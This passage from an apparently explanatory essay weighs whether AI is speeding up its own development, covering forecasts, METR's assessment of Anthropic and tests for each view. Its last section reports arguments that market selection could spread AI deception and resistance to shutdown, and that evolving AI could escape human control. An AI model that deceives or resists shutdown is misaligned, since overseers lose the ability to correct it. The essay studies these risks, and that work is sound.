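| Yudkowsky's seed AI | One | One | One |
| One laboratory's research agents | Thousands | One or a few | One |
| Drexler's network of tools | Thousands | Many | One or many |
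| Hanson's AI industry | Many | Many | Many |

The case of a single laboratory fits the continuation view least well. The work inside such a laboratory is distributed, and its agents produce and select variants as Campbell described. But the agents share a model and an employer, and they can learn from experiments that nobody outside will see. The laboratory could be Hanson's UberTool with copies of the model in place of staff.

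### How long does a lead last?

Secrets in AI have not lasted long so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models had lasted about four months. Researchers at Google could soon examine the internals of a model related to R1 to study how it reasons.

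Broader measurements from that period also suggest that no single project was pulling far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. In October 2025, Epoch used it to estimate that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. The lead also changes hands. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced an OpenAI model at the top of the index.

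These comparisons cover only released models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months the public did not know about the most capable language model that we now know existed at the time. During such a period, a company can use the model in its own research, while its rivals can neither test it nor train on its outputs. The company can also keep its findings private. Salvaggio reports that when METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work, Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report because it might have helped other companies develop similar techniques.

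Hanson's reasons for expecting improvements to spread still apply. Staff change jobs, and laboratories have a motive to release good models because they need revenue from customers to pay for computers. A laboratory that kept its best model secret for years would need another source of money.

But a short lead matters more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead has a system about 19 percent better than its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its system eight times better. The ratio stays at eight as long as the rival improves equally quickly, which it can probably do if it has access to similar models. The ratio grows if the leader's best models speed up only the leader's research, so its growth depends largely on how long companies use their models privately before selling them.

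## What does each view predict, and what would count against it?

Outsiders could, at least in principle, check whether one laboratory's lead keeps growing. The other claims that divide the two views can also become predictions. Of the five questions, those about pace, location and the human share of the work carry over directly. The question of mechanism becomes a question about bottlenecks, because a system with real insight into its own design would need fewer experiments. The question of precedents becomes a question about the wider economy, where earlier technologies took decades to have their full effect. The numbers in the table are only illustrative, since the two sides haven't agreed on any.

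| Prediction about | Break view expects | Continuation view expects | Would count against the break view | Would count against the continuation view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Years of progress in months once AI does the research | Progress near the old trend, or slowly gaining on it | AI does nearly all the research for two years, and progress less than doubles | Several independent measures show five years of earlier progress in one |
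| Location | One laboratory pulls steadily further ahead | Rivals catch up within months | Several laboratories stay level while AI does most of their research | One laboratory's lead in unreleased models grows for years |
| Human share of the work (agreed for now) | Falls to almost nothing | Falls, but people still choose problems and judge results | Years after AI writes all the code, removing people still slows progress | Several generations of models improve just as fast with no people involved |
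| Bottlenecks | AI finds ways around them | Removing one exposes the next | Extra AI researchers add little when computing power is fixed | Progress keeps accelerating for years on fixed computing power |
| Spread to the wider economy (agreed for now) | Very fast once AI can replace researchers | Takes decades | Five years after AI can replace researchers, growth is still about 2 percent | World output grows by 20 percent a year |

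In the two marked rows, the views differ only about what happens once AI can do most research. Until then, both expect people's share of AI research to fall, and neither expects AI to transform the economy. So neither news that AI writes 90 percent of a company's code nor flat productivity figures can show which view is right. Their later predictions differ greatly; *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

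There is already some evidence on location. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, admits that he had also dismissed it, because he thought better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. By November 2026, new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks again. Tadepalli takes this as evidence against the idea that a self-improving leader locks in its position, although he thinks DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind. This evidence is weaker than what the test in the table would provide, because people still direct most of the research at these companies.

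None of the tests requires capability to become infinite, which Ord's result about generation time makes unlikely even in a real explosion.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Capability scores have risen fairly steadily, partly because of how the scale is designed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that Epoch designed its capabilities index to reflect exponential growth. Among the models he discusses, each gain of about five points went with a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. At that rate, a steady rise of 15 points a year would mean that models could complete tasks about eight times as long each year.

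A straight line also doesn't show whether people or AI did the work, since AI's help may only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as chip-design software may have done. The break view predicts little change in the curve until AI can do most of the research, so a smooth curve before then doesn't count against that view. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that current trends would probably lead to an intelligence explosion in three to four years even without accelerating.

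A bend in the trend is ambiguous too. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the company's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates put the model on Epoch's trend. Todd guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's index included more coding tasks. A commenter replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, with one converted to Epoch's scale for comparison with other companies. If so, Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's trend but level with the industry's, which would be consistent with Anthropic catching up.

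Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- chance, or Anthropic catching up
- an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training
- models learning general skills that help with all long tasks
- AI making Anthropic's researchers much faster

Only the last is a feedback loop through AI research, and he thought the first two were the most plausible. Later evidence from inside Anthropic showed a clearer acceleration, but its size depends on how one builds the index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that it could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

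Choosing the indicators in advance stops people from picking whichever curve suits them. Todd said that if Mythos represented six months of progress in two, it should complete six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows a figure of four hours. That is only weak evidence against a sudden acceleration, because it concerns a single model.

### When "it was always happening" can't be wrong

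Karpathy's remark that people have been recursively self-improving for a long time is compatible with almost any future. Someone defending it could say that 2 percent economic growth continues the old process, that a jump to 20 percent is another of the increases in growth seen before, and that AI taking over all research is another case of tools taking over work. Evans and colleagues argue that every earlier intelligence explosion was social and that the next will be too. This is also hard to disprove, because even an explosion inside one company would probably involve many agents trained on human writing, which they could count as social.

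The continuation view becomes testable when someone who holds it names a quantity, a value it won't pass, and a date. Karpathy came close when he predicted that growth would stay at about 2 percent. Anthropic has named a threshold for its own safety planning, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Passing that threshold wouldn't refute the continuation view, since growth rates have doubled before, but someone who holds the view could commit to a higher multiple as the limit.

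Defenders of the break view can also avoid counterevidence by saying that the break hasn't started yet. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that RSI has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, with people increasingly out of the loop and progress likely to keep accelerating. That is reasonable, but forecasters then need to specify which observation would mark that point.

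### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its post *Our first project* gives the main dates: AI agents by 2026, complete automation of coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion late that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, adds that by 2030 AI might have automated enough of the economy to survive without people. But by the time the scenario came out, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, had moved to 2028, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as a fast outcome, at about the 80th percentile. A delay of a year or two would therefore not refute what its authors believed.

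The scenario depends most on its claims about pace, the human share of the work, and bottlenecks. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automating the economy, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. If both are strong, the take-off lasts decades. *AI 2027* rejects the bottleneck to AI progress because better researchers can make better use of the same computers. About half of recent progress came from better methods, so if methods improved ten times as fast, overall progress would be five times as fast, even with no new computers. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that AI could speed up work on methods tenfold without more computing power for experiments.

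Location matters much less here, since a rival with similar AI would speed up too. Another prediction is economic. *ai 2027*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to the project, notes that the scenario forecast $100 billion in revenue for the leading laboratory by mid-2027, to pay for its automated engineers and researchers. FutureSearch itself was less confident that superhuman coders would arrive soon.

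The forecasts have since moved in both directions. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the project now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. In August 2026 the project brought its dates forward slightly. METR then published its study of Anthropic, from which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. If the inference is right, it counts against the expectation of smaller speed-ups before full automation, which had lengthened the forecasts.

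Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could still employ people after that point. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That forecast requires skill at AI research to carry over to other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's study offers no evidence for this, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is hard to collect.

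The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is sensible, but the forecast would need a definition of "substantial", because otherwise almost any missed date could be blamed on a pause somewhere.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the present acceleration is five months ahead of the original scenario, but the scenario was far too optimistic about the length of tasks AI could complete. In the scenario, AI was to be completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, whereas Naam cites Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours. For real work inside AI companies, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards. He concludes that the scenario overestimated the length of real-world tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

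Some of that gap was expected, because METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. A hundredfold gap is also only about seven doublings, which would take less than two and a half years at one doubling every four months. Whether the gap is closing therefore matters more than its size, and Naam finds that it is growing.

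### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the best-known cases for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so they expect AI to matter a great deal. But they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to adopt those products, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well, with more and more human work consisting of directing and checking AI.

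Their argument depends mainly on precedents and on people keeping a share of the work, and it doesn't require AI itself to improve slowly. In a guide to the essay published later in 2025, they warned that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. Capability scores are therefore a poor test of the thesis in either direction, and because their timescale is "decades", they commit to very little before the 2030s. They make two more specific predictions, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither has a deadline, but a good experiment could refute either one.

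In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which is roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. This gives the continuation view a limit, which the claim "it was always happening" lacks. If AI able to automate all white-collar work arrived and spread before 2028, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to accept, by their own standard, that the continuation had ended.

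### Months-long projects by mid-2028

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. The paper uses "explosion" to mean years of advances compressed into months or less. Its 22 authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

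They also report "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations use METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Todd gives a horizon of 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. By mid-2028 the older pace would raise that to about 224 hours, or nearly six working weeks, and the newer pace to more than four working years. Several months falls between these two figures, so the forecast could come true without any further acceleration, and both sides could claim it as a success.

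The break view's distinctive prediction is about what happens after full automation. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that the returns don't fall and nothing else slows progress. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval for λ/β extends below the threshold of 1.

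So the paper's position depends on how fast AI improves, how much of the work humans still do, and what bottlenecks remain. It accepts chip design as an earlier feedback loop, but suggests that AI may differ in how much of the work it does to produce its successor. It makes almost no firm prediction for the period to mid-2028, because it only reports the extrapolations and says that full automation in that period "should be taken seriously". It also acknowledges that nobody has yet defined precisely how to recognise an intelligence explosion.

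The limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Laboratories could test whether experiments must grow this way by checking how often ideas that work on small models also work on their largest ones. The results could settle the question of bottlenecks.

### How far apart are the forecasts?

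In a late-2023 AI Impacts survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same odds that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Zvi puts the chance that a superhuman AI researcher, a much narrower milestone, arrives in 2027 at somewhat under half, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. People who expect gradual change can still expect it soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

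## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside one laboratory. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

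METR saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of training efficiency. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models, at least on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Those numbers are a judgement, and the people on the project did not all agree about it, though Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* presents them as a confidence interval.

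### Where the estimate comes from

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much on the index in one year as they previously did in two.

Some of the most recent scores belong to three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October 2026. Outsiders can't test these models, so they can't check the latest part of the curve. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models.

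The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty, since other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

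METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's pace in those years was a quarter below normal, a real speed-up of 1.4 times would look like one of nearly 1.9 times.

The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. In a short study from March 2026, listed in its *Notes*, METR found that the maintainers of real software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. But METR also has evidence that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact.

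### How METR identified the cause

Much of METR's public argument consists of ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. The obvious one is more computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was certainly using more computing power, and steady growth in it could help explain steady progress, but it would not explain why progress became faster.

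Anthropic might also have hired many more people, found a large new source of data, or made a research breakthrough. Rodriguez reports that any of these could have started the acceleration, but that they can't explain why it lasted so long. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It tentatively guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

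Suppose the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred. AI's effect is therefore somewhat smaller than the overall doubling.

Reasoning by elimination is only as reliable as its list of alternatives. A breakthrough can produce gains for more than a year if it opens up a new way of training models, as the first reasoning models did. METR may well have had good evidence against this explanation, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version.

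The more direct evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, who told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working autonomously. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, people using the best internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the estimate with Mythos 5 was about half that.

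METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, it had already criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey, objecting to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions (METR, 2026). It also said its own research had found such answers hard to calibrate.

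### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and that its own conclusions depended partly on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision by writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know how much AI was contributing. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

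In August, Anthropic publicly claimed less than its private figures suggested, although it was about to sell shares to the public and investors might pay more for a company whose product improves itself. It said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

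The factor of two matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company can count expected as well as observed progress, provided AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models might already have crossed the threshold, but METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

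On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had said that it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the one to investors is partly a forecast and adds little independent support to METR's estimate.

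Most other evidence about automated research also depends on what companies choose to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these releases patchy and voluntary. METR had much better access than other outsiders, but only to one company, so its results can't show how much AI is speeding up work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

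### More code, faster research and faster progress

The laboratories' own figures seem to disagree with each other mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Share of merged code written by Claude in May | More than 80 percent |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Code merged per engineer, compared with earlier years | 8 times |
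| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of AI research that Claude led in August | 26 percent |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Length of well-defined research task its AI can do, in human working time | A few days |
| METR, November 2026 | Growth of Anthropic's capability scores | 1.9 times |

Figures for code output are the easiest to collect, but they are the least direct measure of whether AI development is speeding up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Anthropic also tested how much faster each new model could make some training code run. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which adds that Anthropic's figures are unaudited. The models got much better at this one task, but speeding up one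 part of training may save little time overall. AlphaEvolve's faster calculation cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent.

Anthropic's September figure is closer to a measure of research. Claude's share of the work had been below 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems had reached the level of an "automated research intern", but people still set the company's research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

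METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could achieve. Others at METR disagreed.

The result of such a calculation depends on how much code contributes to a researcher's output and how well it can substitute for other work, such as reading and planning. In a simple version where each can partly make up for less of the other, if code accounts for a third of the output, eight times as much code doubles it, because 2 is the cube root of 8. If code accounts for half, output rises 2.8-fold. But if extra code is useless without more time to think about it, output may hardly rise. Kwa also had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before AI, which Anthropic's own warning makes doubtful.

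Faster research, in turn, produces a smaller rise in the pace of overall progress. Cotra works backward from METR's estimate to show why. Her argument has two main steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
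2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of roughly four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would speed up progress less, since people on large teams get in each other's way, and she doubts that Anthropic could have gained this much speed by hiring.

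Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. Both numbers are uncertain, however, which makes the match less impressive. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the nine in the second step would fall to about five. Still, the match shows that a twofold rise in progress is compatible with very large gains for individual researchers.

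Such large gains seemed unlikely only months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted that claim strictly, to mean that AI helps as much as if employees did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The post called such a gain very unlikely, but said that believing in it would radically shorten its forecasts.

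### A jump or a loop

A faster pace might be a one-time gain from a useful tool or the start of a loop that keeps accelerating. Jones's equation shows how the two differ. Suppose a laboratory's software and research staff both double every year, and λ and β are both 0.5. If the laboratory then gets a tool as useful as quadrupling its staff, software progress immediately doubles in speed. Its later course depends on whether the tool improves.

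| Years after the tool arrives | The tool never improves | Its help doubles every year | Its help triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times the old pace | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If the tool never improves, the pace falls back toward normal as ideas get harder to find. The laboratory stays about two years ahead of where it would have been, but the lead stops growing. Just to keep the doubled pace, the laboratory needs the tool to become as useful as multiplying the staff by 8, then 16, then 32.

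If a tool's help triples every year, the pace of progress levels off at about 2.6 times its old value. Progress keeps speeding up only if the help grows by a rising percentage, as it would with a returns parameter above 1.

METR's main result can't distinguish between a pace that was slipping back, holding steady or still rising, because it compares only two average rates, one before October 2025 and one after. In the first column of the table, the pace still averages about 1.7 over the first year, which is inside METR's confidence interval.

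Other observations suggest more than a single jump. METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. The staff polls, if reliable, also suggest this, since AI's help would have doubled within a few months, much faster than the yearly doubling that keeps the pace constant in the example. Zvi accepts that the released models alone could support a case for one sudden step at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

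Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds matters more than the date. A year of faster progress shows that AI can be very useful for AI research, but the gains will compound only if the next few models speed up research more than its increasing difficulty slows it down.

### Studies from before November

Several studies that found weaker feedback predate METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that feedback from AI was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In September, Naam calculated that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion.

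Such estimates depend partly on how much AI already adds to progress at a leading laboratory, and METR's results change that input. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. If AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the speed-up is about 70%, more than twice the top of that range. Any calculation that assumed a small contribution from AI needs redoing, including Naam's if his did.

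But METR did not publish an estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, or of how much extra help each gain in capability brings. These two quantities determine whether the loop can run away, and a large contribution at one moment is compatible with many values of both. The July conclusion also still holds because it was about acceleration without growth in outside inputs, and Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period METR studied.

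In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Anyone can check these records, but they omit whatever companies keep secret, and new methods can take months to appear in published work. The study is therefore weak evidence about models that finished training in July or later. It would be worth repeating in a year because, if the gains at Anthropic extend beyond well-specified tasks, faster progress there should eventually lead to more discoveries elsewhere.

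### Pace, people and bottlenecks

The pace of two years' progress in one year comes from a single index at one company. It is well short of the five years' progress in one year that would count against the continuation view, but it is still a substantial departure from the old trend, so someone who expects progress to stay near that trend should become less confident. The corresponding test of the break view hasn't started, because it requires AI to do nearly all the research for two years.

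The evidence so far on people's share of the work favours neither side, because both expected that share to fall. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The test is whether models keep improving as fast without people involved, and no laboratory has reported trying that.

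The results on bottlenecks slightly favor the break view. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new methods, computing power or data would seriously limit progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic removed that analysis too. If the need for experiments were as severe a limit as some economists expect, AI assistance should have helped much less than METR estimates. But Anthropic kept adding computing power, which may have postponed the problem. A laboratory could test this by holding one research team's computing power constant for several months, giving the team each new model as it arrives, and measuring whether its progress keeps speeding up.

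## Is a continuation safer than a break?

People who accept that AI is speeding up its own development still disagree about how worried to be. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calling the move towards fully autonomous RSI probably the worst idea in human history. It also quotes the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, who says that, on a more grounded view, a kind of RSI has been going on for a while. Thickstun's account sounds safer, because a gradual process spread over many people seems to leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

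Aviation became safe in this way. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, the authorities grounded the rest, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later aircraft to withstand it. Antibiotic resistance has also developed gradually and in many places, and Alexander Fleming warned about it in 1945, yet it has kept getting worse. Unlike a cracked airframe, resistant bacteria make copies of themselves, and each course of antibiotics kills their competitors. Extra time helps only if people can find a mistake and remove it faster than it spreads.

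### Selection for traits that nobody wanted

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known argument that a distributed process could go badly. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to adapt AI agents to many uses, copy the most successful and abandon the rest, which would meet Campbell's conditions. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a rival tells its agents not to get caught, the rival's agents have more options. They will generally do better, so other companies will copy them. Deception and resistance to shutdown could spread in the same way without any developer wanting them. One careful developer wouldn't prevent this, because less careful ones could outcompete it.

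Hendrycks supports this with general reasoning and with stories he labels as fictional. How far such traits would spread depends on how reliably courts and customers catch rule-breakers.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested part of the mechanism in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They set up markets of 20 agents that all ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which got a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were correct.

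One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored errors but charged one unit for each token, or word fragment, that an agent wrote. Agents started with 1,000 units, so one that wrote 309 tokens a round, the initial average, went bankrupt in its fifth round. In a third version, the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
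|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market never rewarded mistakes, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more errors. Accuracy did not collapse when agents were removed at random, so the rewriting of prompts can't explain the result. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

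The experiment shows that selection can change a trait that nobody put a price on, which is a weaker claim than Hendrycks's. No agent became deceptive or sought power. The market that fined errors produced accurate agents, so buyers can get what they want if they check for it. Real customers would soon notice that 90 percent of the answers were wrong, but the worrying traits are the ones they can't easily check.

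The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks AI systems are more like domestic animals than wild ones. People choose which systems to copy, and they mostly want obedient and helpful ones. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, none of which tries to dominate people. When a model appears to deceive its users, its developer trains the behaviour out of the next version. But developers can only train against the deception they detect, and doing so could favour whatever deception they miss.

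### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens in an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that current research may soon lead to the ecosystem scenario, which could be another major evolutionary transition. Szathmáry is the biologist whose count of earlier transitions Roodman used.

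*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives reasons to expect control of evolving AI to fail. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it selects most strongly for systems that escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farm animals stayed manageable because breeders selected for traits that had little to do with control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them. An AI wouldn't need human-level intelligence to do harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts' behaviour.

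Experiments with digital organisms provide the best evidence for the ecosystem scenario. In Tierra, a program from the early 1990s, short pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that nobody had designed, and they used other programs' code to reproduce. The comparison is limited, though, because Tierra's organisms did not have to satisfy human customers and never ran outside their sandbox.

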